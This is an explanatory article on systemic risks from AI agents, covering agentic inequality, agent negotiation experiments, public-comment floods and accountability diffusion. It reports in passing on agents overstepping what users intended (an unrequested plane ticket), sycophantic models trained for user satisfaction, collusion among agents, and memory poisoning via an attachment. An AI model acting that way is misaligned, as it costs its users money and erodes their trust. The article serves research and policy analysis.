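# Systemic risks from AI agents to equality, the marketplace of ideas and accountability

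## What makes a risk from AI agents systemic

A systemic risk from AI agents is the risk that the combined actions of many agents, rather than those of any single agent, will damage an institution, a market or a whole society. Here, an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting through software with little supervision. Since about 2023, some researchers have argued that agents could cause serious harm of this kind even if each one works exactly as its makers and users intend.

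The argument is that AI agents might increase inequality, because people and companies with better agents, or more of them, might gain at everyone else's expense. Agents might also damage the marketplace of ideas, the open competition between views that, in theory, tends to bring out the truth or the better view. Accountability means that an actor must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. It might weaken when long chains of software stand between a decision and any person.

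### What an agent consists of

Present-day agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. On its own, such a model only turns text into more text. Developers surround it with ordinary software, called scaffolding, that gives it memory and tools. *AI Agent Governance* (Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz, 2025), a field guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes both the model and the scaffolding. Short-term memory is the text the model can take in at one time, and long-term memory is often a database outside the model. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search or a payment service.

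An agent's model, tools, scaffolding and memory work in a loop. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, looks through their bibliographies and writes the notes. An agent needs only the subject. The model splits the job into smaller ones and calls the search tool, and the scaffolding passes the results back. The model then selects what to open next, saves notes to memory, revises the plan if a search turns up nothing, and repeats the process until the review is complete. The person never specifies which papers are relevant. Memory makes the loop more useful but also more fragile. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent that reads a poisoned attachment, acts on it and remembers it has a lasting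 fault, which a system without memory could not have.

Agency comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and found that all of them include autonomy, meaning that the system acts without step-by-step direction. They rate systems on autonomy and three other scales: how much a system can change in its surroundings, how complex its goals are, and how many kinds of task it can handle. Writers on systemic risk worry about agents that can handle many kinds of task, unlike AlphaGo, which only plays Go.

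An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The term comes from economics, where principal-agent theory deals with people who delegate work to others whose incentives and information differ from their own. Chan and colleagues apply the theory to humans as principals and algorithms as agents. A commercial agent usually involves several parties. In the OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) distinguish the developer of the model, the deployer who builds a product on it, and the user who sets the goal. For instance, a scheduling assistant may run on one company's model, inside another company's app, at a customer's request.

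Agents have quickly become much more capable. In tests from 2024 that Kraprayoon and colleagues report, agents did about as well as people on software, security and machine-learning tasks that take a person half an hour, but completed fewer than one in five of the tasks that take a person more than an hour. At the end of 2026, agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they work alone or in large teams. Google's chief executive said in late 2024 that AI generated over a quarter of the company's new code, and AI now writes most of the new code at the leading AI companies. Other organisations already use agents in daily operations and are moving towards connecting them with one another's agents, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government.

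### One bad action and many acceptable ones

Much of the work on AI safety deals with individual harm. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. A single agent's mistake cost one person money, and it is fairly easy to identify who could have prevented it. The developer could have built a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have chosen not to delegate them, and even the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

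*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with none of these features. A public agency invites comments on a proposal and checks identities strictly, so nobody can easily pose as a thousand people. Most citizens, however, now write with the help of AI. Officials have long judged roughly how much the public knows and cares by how many comments arrive and how coherent, polished and well argued they are. Those signs were informative because writing well took effort. Now that it takes hardly any, a fluent four-page letter may reflect a week's thought or ten seconds' thought, and officials cannot tell which. Every comment is genuine and admissible, yet the agency misreads the public. Filtering individual outputs would not help, because none of them is bad.

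Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call such dangers sociopolitical risks. Their definition starts from collective self-determination, a society's capacity to form shared judgements about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. The social half of this capacity is citizens forming, disputing and revising their beliefs without systematic distortion. The political half is institutions registering what citizens want, turning it into decisions and answering for the results. A risk is sociopolitical if it degrades either half or weakens the connection between them. In the comment case, the connection is lost because officials' decisions no longer follow citizens' views, even though citizens still hold views and officials still decide.

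This definition covers models that behave well. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that some of the risks come from cost and scale, and would persist however closely developers aligned their models with human intentions. Others come from alignment methods. For example, training for user satisfaction can produce a model that agrees with whatever its user already believes. The researchers do not claim that AI created the underlying problems, since organised and wealthy groups had the advantage in public consultations long before it. They also grant that the falling costs behind some of these risks might make new kinds of institution possible.

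### Systemic risk in finance and in EU law

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) note in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that the phrase "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that an entire financial system or market will collapse because its parts depend on one another. For example, a bank's failure can leave its creditors unable to pay their own debts, which spreads the failure to others.

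The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk differently, as Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) note in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, which quotes the definition in full. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant effect on the EU's market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the company that makes a model to those that build on it and sell the results.

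The financial meaning depends on the ties between the parts of a system, while the legal meaning depends on the size of the harm and its source. A risk can therefore fit one meaning without fitting the other. Recital 110, an explanatory passage of the Act, lists the ways in which a model might make biological weapons easier to obtain. One attacker with one model would be enough for that, without any build-up of small actions. The flood of polished comments, by contrast, may fit only the financial meaning. It would harm democratic processes, which the recital also lists, but fairly modest models can write a good letter to an agency, so it is arguable whether the harm is "specific to" high-impact capabilities.

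Systemic risks also differ in speed. Darius and colleagues separate sudden catastrophes, such as a blackout after a mistake in an AI-run power grid, from slow, large-scale erosion, such as growing polarisation on social media. Finance is mostly concerned with the sudden kind, while much of the harm that writers on agents describe is slow. These writers take from finance the idea that relations among the parts of a system can do damage that no part does alone, and from the Act the idea that society can be harmed.

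The literature on systemic risks from AI is broad. Uuk and colleagues screened 1,781 documents, kept 86, and sorted the risks they found into 13 categories, including the economy, information, governance, power, warfare and harm to animals. They recorded what academics had written without assessing how plausible it was.

### How the idea took shape

In 2023, when the nearest thing to a general-purpose agent was AutoGPT, an open-source program that chained together calls to the model GPT-4, Chan and colleagues argued for anticipating harms before capable agents arrived. They defined a systemic harm as one "pervasively embedded in society" and a delayed harm as one whose cause takes time to have its effect. Even systems that make only low-stakes decisions can produce both, they argued, because actions that each look trivial can add up to destructive effects that are hard to undo. They pointed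 to evidence from 2022 that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. Each recommended rent is a minor business decision, but a great many from the same algorithm can affect prices across a market. Chan and colleagues also insisted that describing a system as having agency does not reduce the responsibility of the people who build and use it.

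Later that year, the OpenAI white paper ended by listing indirect impacts that people might miss by focusing on individual harms: races to adopt agents, the displacement of workers, shifts in the balance between attack and defence, and failures that affect many systems at once.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) is a book-length study by 57 authors, most of them at Google DeepMind and Google. It defines an assistant as a system that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. The chapter on cooperation explains why loyal assistants can still produce a bad result. In a collective action problem, the group does best if all cooperate, but each assistant can gain more for its own user by defecting while the others cooperate. For example, if every assistant reserved three restaurant tables and cancelled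 two at the last minute, each would serve its user well, but restaurants would eventually stop taking reservations. Other chapters cover unequal access to assistants and misinformation. Gabriel and colleagues therefore argue that alignment involves four parties, namely the assistant, its user, its developer and society.

The next large work, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), leaves out any risk that a single AI system could pose in much the same way. It sorts the rest into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents that ought to compete, such as sellers in a market, cooperate instead. One experiment shows a simple case of miscoordination. The researchers trained one copy of a language model on American driving rules, under which cars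 pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which cars pull to the left, then put both on the same simulated road. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 runs, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, although each convention works among drivers who share it. The test was small, used an old model and bears on traffic more than on society, but it shows that testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave together.

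In the same report's chapter on ethics, Hammond and colleagues list three social harms: agentic inequality, epistemic destabilisation (more and better misinformation, and recommendations that entrench what people already believe) and accountability diffusion.

Also in 2025, the field guide by Kraprayoon and colleagues listed mass unemployment and the concentration of power under a separate heading for risks that might appear only when agents are in wide use. Power could gather around those who build and finance agents. It could also gather around political leaders, who have traditionally needed the support of part of the population to stay in office. They might need less of that support if agents handled surveillance and repression. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then focused on the institutions that receive agents' output instead of the agents themselves. Their work overlaps with a literature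 on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more of the economy, culture and government.

### The argument in numbered steps

Put together, these works give an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI agents spread widely through companies, households and public bodies.
2. Their effects add up, or the agents interact, so that the total can be harmful where no single action is.
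3. Existing institutions depend on the limits of human speed, effort and numbers.
4. Those institutions adapt more slowly than agents spread.
5. So inequality widens, public debate gets worse and accountability weakens.

The case for premise 1 is mostly economic. A more agentic system needs less human labour to run, as Chan and colleagues observe, and may find solutions that no person would have thought of. A company that holds back therefore risks falling behind competitors. In 2024, on tasks that agents and people could both do well, an agent cost on average about one-thirtieth of the median hourly wage of an American with a bachelor's degree, according to the field guide. Klarna, a payments company, reported that year that its customer-service agents were doing the work of about 700 full-time employees.

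Premise 2 contains two mechanisms that need different conditions. Adding up requires only a large number of actions. The comments sent to the agency, for example, don't affect one another, but there are too many good ones. Interaction requires agents that respond to one another or to the same signal. In "hyperswitching", an example from Kraprayoon and colleagues, AI assistants move millions of customers at once from one provider to a slightly cheaper one. Each customer saves a little, but the abandoned company may fail, much as a bank does in a run.

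The third premise, from Hammond and colleagues, is that many social processes, from the mundane to the critical, function only because there are physical limits on how many people there are and what they can do. These limits rarely appear in written rules because nobody needed to include them. For example, a complaints office can promise to answer every letter as long as most people with a grievance never write one. Oversight similarly depends on the pace of the activity being overseen. In a fictional scenario in the field guide, regulators' tools for tracking activity that unfolds over hours or days are useless against agents that start thousands of linked processes within seconds.

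Premise 4 compares the speed of adoption with the speed of reform, so it fails if adoption is slow enough or reform is quick enough. In that case agents would still do damage, but only temporarily, because the agency would find another way to learn what the public thinks. Those who accept the premise argue that governance is lagging behind AI. Kraprayoon and colleagues judged in 2025 that agents' capabilities were rapidly outstripping work on how to govern them, and that few researchers were doing that work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats the failure of regulation to keep pace with AI as a risk in its own right.

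Human limits affect equality, the marketplace of ideas and accountability in different ways. In bargaining and competition, even a rich person can attend to only so much in a day, and agents raise that limit for whoever can pay for them. In public debate, the effort of writing has kept the volume down and made a long letter some evidence that its writer is sincere. Accountability has depended on decisions being few and slow enough for somebody to trace them to a person. Hammond and colleagues warn that what emerges from many agents working together may be difficult or even impossible to attribute to any one of them.

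## How unequal access to agents becomes unequal power

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic inequality as the differences in power and outcomes that may arise when some people and companies have access to agents and others don't, or when some have more or better agents than others. The paper is mostly conceptual and leaves open whether agents will widen or narrow existing divides. Two of its four authors, Iason Gabriel and Lewis Hammond, were also first authors on the studies described above of AI assistants and multi-agent risks, respectively.

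### Availability, quality and quantity

In this framework, availability has two layers. Structural availability depends on whether a company offers the agent where the user lives, whether the law allows it, and whether the local infrastructure can run it. Accessibility depends on whether the user can afford the agent, instruct it in their own language and work out how to use it. People with access to a model may still lack a working agent, because good scaffolding is still new and only a few providers offer it. Some people choose not to use agents, which Sharp and colleagues do not count as a barrier.

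An agent's quality has five axes. Core intelligence covers its knowledge, reasoning and planning. Speed and throughput depend on the hardware behind it. Reliability is how consistently it performs. Tool use is what it can reach and operate, such as a private database or a live data feed. Disposition is how it tends to behave. An aggressive agent, for instance, may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service. Gaps can close on one axis and stay open on another. For example, reasoning might become cheap while banks and software platforms still decide whose agents may connect to them. Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, because core intelligence determines how hard a task an agent can take on and tool use determines whether it can act or only advise.

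Unlike the other axes, disposition has no best value. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners who both much prefer a fashionable restaurant to a mediocre one and think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. One takes the chance and the other books the mediocre place. Neither is making a mistake, but an assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't tell which option to choose for each of them. A poor household has good reason to refuse gambles that a rich one can afford to lose, so an agent with one fixed attitude to risk will serve some users better than others.

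Quantity is the number of agents a person or organisation can run. Its value depends on how much the agents resemble one another.

### What ten attempts are worth

Suppose that an agent succeeds at a difficult task with probability 0.2. Ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.89. Even eight independent attempts (0.83) do slightly better than one attempt by a much stronger agent that succeeds 80% of the time. More attempts can therefore make up for a weaker agent. But if the ten attempts are copies that fail together, the probability stays at 0.2, even though the user has paid for all ten.

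Real agents fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half of all tasks are beyond every copy, and that on the other half each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.4. A single attempt still has a 0.2 chance of success overall. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^10), or just under 0.5, and further attempts cannot raise it above 0.5.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured such a ceiling, the share of problems that at least one model solves, for 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted that only about 2.3% would defeat them all. The ceiling was still high, at about 95%, but users could rarely reach it because they couldn't tell from a question which model would answer it correctly. Combining models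 rarely beat using the best one.

Sharp and colleagues cite three other studies from 2026 on this point. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues had groups of agents vote on answers to seven standard tests. Groups of identical agents stopped improving at about four members, and sixteen identical agents averaged 65.3%. Two agents with different models and instructions averaged 67.7%. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues found that one agent playing every role in turn did about as well as a team built on the same model, usually at a lower estimated cost.

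The third study, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compared a team of small agents with a single model four times as large that had the same kinds of tools. The team matched the single model on a test of general assistance, beat it by 55% to 45% on competition mathematics, and scored slightly lower on two other tests. All the team's models came from one family, so the result is better evidence for dividing up the work well than for mixed teams, which Sharp and colleagues cite it to support. Most of the gain came from letting the coordinating agent reason before it assigned tasks.

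The experiments by Yang, Xu and Żywot used small or older models, and stronger models may be less diverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models are wrong, the more accurate ones agree with one another more often.

The figure of 0.89 also holds only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly for 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For computer code, automatic tests can often identify the successful attempt. In many contests, the other side identifies it. For example, a company that submits ten bids needs only one to be accepted.

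Correlation between agents does not reduce the amount of separate work they can do in parallel. A company with a thousand identical agents can assign each to a different customer. A shared fault would affect all thousand conversations, but until then the company gets a thousand times as much work done as it would with one agent. The claim that quantity brings power is therefore better supported by the volume of work than by repeated attempts at one problem.

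### Delegates and tools

Sharp and colleagues argue that agents will not simply repeat earlier technological divides, because people delegate to agents rather than using them as tools. They say one new feature is that people can scale up delegation, so running many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning better equipment. Another is that agents compete directly, bidding and bargaining against other people's agents.

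Parts of the framework already appear in research on the digital divide, the gap between people who benefit from computers and the internet and people who do not. Sharp and colleagues credit work from 2003 to 2005 by Neil Selwyn, Jan van Dijk and Mark Warschauer with the point that formal access does not guarantee effective use. Sharp and colleagues' two layers of availability apply this point to agents. Differences in agent quality also have precedents, such as the difference between slow and fast internet connections.

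Delegating work to agents is a bigger change than getting a better tool. A better spreadsheet makes an hour of work more productive, but its owner still has to spend the hour, and a second copy adds nothing. Ten agents can do ten jobs while their owner sleeps. Money can therefore buy action without using much of the buyer's time, which was already possible in some industries but not with most earlier consumer technology. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with high-frequency trading, in which programs have long traded shares against one another in fractions of a second. Agents would extend this kind of competition from a few specialised markets to ordinary life.

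Human staff may be a closer comparison than computers. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that societies already tolerate large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers. Most people have no staff at all, so a cheap agent might be their first delegate. If a person's first agent is worth far more than their thousandth, agents could narrow the gap between people with staff and people without, even though the rich would run many more of them. However, in November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own real work tasks, and that none met its standard for an employee.

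Agents also differ in how fully they act as delegates. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast a proxy, which copies its user's attitude to risk, with an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. The more fully an agent acts as a delegate, the less its user's skill should matter. Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to become less important as people give instructions in plain language, but they think results will depend on what users know about their field and how well they oversee their agents. A field experiment in Kenya shows how much such judgement can matter.

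### A free AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. They gave 322 owners, chosen at random, free and unlimited use of a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 received business guides written for small firms in developing economies. The owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys beforehand and four afterwards, and the researchers combined these figures into one index of performance.

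On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. It made businesses that started below the median perform nearly 10% worse, and may have made those that started above it perform over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Otis and colleagues calculated that if the assistant had no effect, the probability of a result at least that extreme would be 0.02 for the weaker businesses and 0.09 for the stronger ones.

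Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference came from how they used it. In an earlier version of the study, Otis and colleagues report that weaker owners were especially likely to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and spend on advertising, which can lower income and raise costs. Stronger owners chose changes that suited their own business, such as a backup power source for blackouts or a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

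Other experiments, on tasks such as writing and customer support, have found that AI helps less experienced workers most. Otis and colleagues suggest that those tasks are well defined, so most of the advice is either good or bad for everybody, while advice on running a business mixes good and bad suggestions that the user has to tell apart. The Kenyan assistant only gave advice, and the surveys followed the businesses for about two months after they received it. An agent that carried out its own suggestions might choose better than a struggling owner, or it might make the same poor choices, such as cutting prices, sooner.

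### Who can get an agent

The extended version of Dots, an agent from OpenAI, cost at least $100 a month in autumn 2026, according to *«Воспользоваться ИИ-агентами смогут не все»* ("Not everyone will be able to use AI agents") (Lubnina, 2026), a Russian radio report that draws on the news site Rest of World. Before the Kenyan experiment, the businesses in it made an average profit of about 19,600 shillings a month, or roughly $120 at the exchange rate in the 2024 version of the study, so the subscription would have taken most of that profit.

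Many people lack even internet access. In 2025, 36% of Africans used the internet, against 92% of Europeans, according to United Nations figures that Lubnina quotes. Agents also need better connections than people do. Analysts at the network company Cisco calculated that an agent generates 450% more traffic than a person. The models underlying agents also work less well in many languages other than English.

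Figures on AI use mostly cover chatbots and similar tools. *The 12-Point Gap*, in the newsletter scenarica, reports that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, against 15.4% in the Global South. The gap had grown from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points in six months. A percentage-point gap often widens while a technology is spreading everywhere, so this growth doesn't show that poorer countries will stay behind.

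AI use also varies widely within the Global South, and the sharpest divide is between the poorest countries and everyone else. *The Next Great Divergence*, a United Nations Development Programme report, estimates that nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries, but that usage in many low-income countries is only about 5%. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* finds that middle-income countries produced over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025, while low-income countries produced less than 1%.

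These figures do not measure how many agents people run or how good those agents are. Sharp and colleagues say researchers still need to develop measures of agent use by income decile and of the performance gap between free and premium agents.

### What a falling price changes

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. The rate varies with the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. If subscription prices fell at the 13-fold rate, a subscription that costs $100 a month today would cost about $8 a month in a year and 60 cents in two. Agents may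 get cheaper more slowly than single answers, because harder tasks take more steps and each step costs money.

Models that anyone can download are also close behind the best. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card lagged by a year or less. A free model still needs hardware and people who can set it up, as Sharp and colleagues point out, and a bank can still refuse access to an agent built on it.

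Whether last year's level is good enough depends on the task. It is enough for filling in a tax form, because a correct form can't be improved. In the earlier example, each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.2. If a poor user can afford one attempt and a rich user ten, their chances of success are 0.2 and 0.89. If the price then falls 13-fold and their budgets stay the same, they can afford 13 and 130 attempts, and their chances rise to about 0.95 and almost 1. The gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to about 5.

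Suppose the two are competing for one contract, and the buyer picks at random among equally good bids. A company that submits ten bids to its rival's one will win ten times out of eleven, and the odds are the same with 130 bids to 13. The fall in price doesn't change the odds, because it gives both sides 13 times as many bids. Relative quality can matter too. Tomašev and colleagues cite early experiments in which stronger assistants negotiated better deals for their users, and in such a contest a three-month lag could matter however cheap the older model is. A rule of one bid per company would remove the advantage of numbers, but a company with a better agent would still have an advantage.

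An advantage becomes lasting power if its holder can use it to gain further advantages. Sharp and colleagues describe one such loop, in which a dominant company trains better agents on its private data, the agents improve its service, the better service attracts more users, and those users supply more data. They also describe the opposite possibility, that cheap agents let a start-up do work that once needed a large staff. Falling prices help the start-up with its other needs but do not give it the dominant company's data.

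### A guaranteed agent for everyone

Sharp and colleagues discuss one remedy, universal basic agency, the idea that every citizen is entitled to an AI agent as a matter of justice. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls's notion of a primary good, something people need whatever their aims in life, such as income or basic liberties. Citizens would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, along with the means to use it. This is a minimum, and some people could still have better agents or more of them.

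A government could run such an agent itself or subsidise private ones. The case for either is strongest where the user has no opponent. For example, an agent could find the benefits that a family qualifies for and complete the forms, which are a particular burden for people on low incomes. A basic agent would help less where the user has an opponent, since it may still lose to a premium one, but it would help people who would otherwise face a company's agent with none of their own.

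The cost of guaranteeing everyone a minimum standard of agent depends on how a government defines that standard. At today's $100 a month, agents for a million people would cost $1.2 billion a year. If the standard stayed fixed and prices fell 13-fold, the annual cost would fall to about $92 million. A standard that rose with the best agents on the market might never become cheap, but only that kind would protect people when they compete against others with better agents.

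Sharp and colleagues concede several other drawbacks. Guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition, which might increase inequality. Governments have a mixed record of running digital services. Forcing companies to share computing power could take it away from large projects with substantial benefits for society, and capping the power of agents could hold back innovation. Timing is also difficult, because rules made early would be based on guesses, but waiting lets habits form that are hard to change. People with few alternatives would rely most on a public agent, so its faults and interruptions would hurt them most. Subsidies would avoid dependence on a single public provider, but they might pay for agents whose makers have a stake in what the user does.

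The Kenyan experiment in effect tested free provision on a small scale, and the businesses that most needed help ended up worse off. A government planning a public agent could first run a similar trial and examine the results for its weakest users separately, because an average can hide harm to them.

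## What happens when agents buy, sell and bargain for people

Differences between agents have their most direct financial effect in negotiations, where whatever one side gains on price, the other loses. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to handle supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026, as Colville notes in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026).

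A delegated purchase starts with an instruction from the buyer, such as "find me a bicycle for under $100". The buyer's agent searches for sellers and makes an offer. The seller's agent replies with a counter-offer, and the two bargain until they agree or give up. If they agree, the buyer's agent pays. The buyer may see nothing between the instruction and the receipt. A weak agent can lose money at any step, for example by missing the best seller, conceding too early or paying more than the buyer allowed. A disloyal agent may do every step well and still cost the buyer money by favouring sellers who pay the agent's maker.

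### What a weaker agent costs

Suppose a buyer values a good at $100 and the seller's cost is $60. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $40 difference is the surplus they have to divide. With equal bargaining power, they settle on $80 and each gains $20. If the buyer has a weaker agent that wins only 40% of the surplus, the buyer pays $84 and gains $16, which is $4 less than with an equally matched agent. The total surplus is still $40, so the loss would not appear in figures for total trade. But a retailer that wins an extra $4 from each of a million customers gains an extra $4 million.

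The buyer may still be right to use the weaker agent. Someone who could haggle the price down to $80 in person does better by delegating if haggling would take time worth more than the extra $4 it saves. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect people to use agents both to make better decisions and to make equally good or even worse ones with far less effort. They also expect agents to take on tasks that people would otherwise never attempt. If haggling would take time worth more than $20, the buyer would not have bothered, so even the weak agent leaves them $16 better off.

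Failed deals can cost as much as bad prices. An agent that insists on half the surplus but closes only four deals in five gains an average of $16 per attempt (0.8 × $20), the same as one that always settles at $84.

### Instructions and search

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested how much instructions matter. Each participant wrote instructions for an agent to negotiate over a used Toyota Camry, both as buyer and as seller. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants could practice with their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked, and they earned a bonus that grew with the share their agents won.

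Although everyone had the same goal, the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated the same deal in person. Differences between the written instructions explained 63% of the variation. The writers' measured characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17%, although the agents had no information about these characteristics. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, the gender gap was the reverse of the one between human negotiators. Better models made little difference. Imas and his co-authors call skill at instructing agents "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. Their result is evidence against the hope that plain-language instructions will make users' skill unimportant.

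An instruction can also leave out something the user would never think to mention. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Once it has its instructions, the agent must find a seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. In the restaurant version, each customer wanted particular dishes and amenities, such as live music. The customer valued a complete match at twice the dishes' average price and anything less at nothing. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best-matching businesses, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain for customers.

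The agents did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. All of them tended to accept the first proposal that arrived, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. A large company with quick agents could then take customers from a small one that offered them more. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the design of their market caused part of the problem, and newer models may compare more offers before accepting one.

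### Offers, counter-offers and payment

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers estimated with GPT-4o. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, and each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in both roles, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest overall.

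To measure what a weaker agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues took deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, as their baseline, then replaced one copy with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. In the example with a fair price of $80, a buyer who paid 2% more would still gain over $18 instead of $20. A seller who received 14% less would get about $69 and gain only $9. The percentages come from 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, and the average payment was over $1.4 million, so expensive property weighs heavily in them. Still, they suggest that a small shop would lose more by using a weak agent than its customers would.

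Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real belongings and real money. In December 2025 the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and interviewed them about what they would like to buy and sell. Agents then traded for them, without consulting them, in four parallel markets. Two markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one market's deals counted, and its agents agreed on 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total.

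Anthropic compared sales of the same item and found that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Some of the gap may come from Opus finding better opportunities, since the agents chose which deals to pursue.

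Participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale of fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The volunteers were trading cheap items with colleagues, and people might check more carefully when buying a car. But competition between makers of agents works only if customers can tell when they have a bad agent.

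In *Project Deal*, the choice of model had a significant effect on prices, but telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not. Imas and his co-authors found almost the reverse. One possible reason is that Anthropic built its agents' instructions from interviews of under ten minutes, which left most of the strategy to the model, while participants in the Camry experiment wrote and tested whole strategies.

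Other experiments also suggest that the more capable model does not always get the better deal. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its results, except within Google's Gemini family. Monopoly sellers got higher prices in those tests, so the buyer's alternatives mattered as well as the buyer's agent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, reports that capable models tended to agree on balanced splits of the margin, and that a company using one as its buyer would not necessarily pay less. When the researchers tripled the available margin, the flagship model's split stayed fairly stable, while those of two smaller models moved in the buyer's favour.

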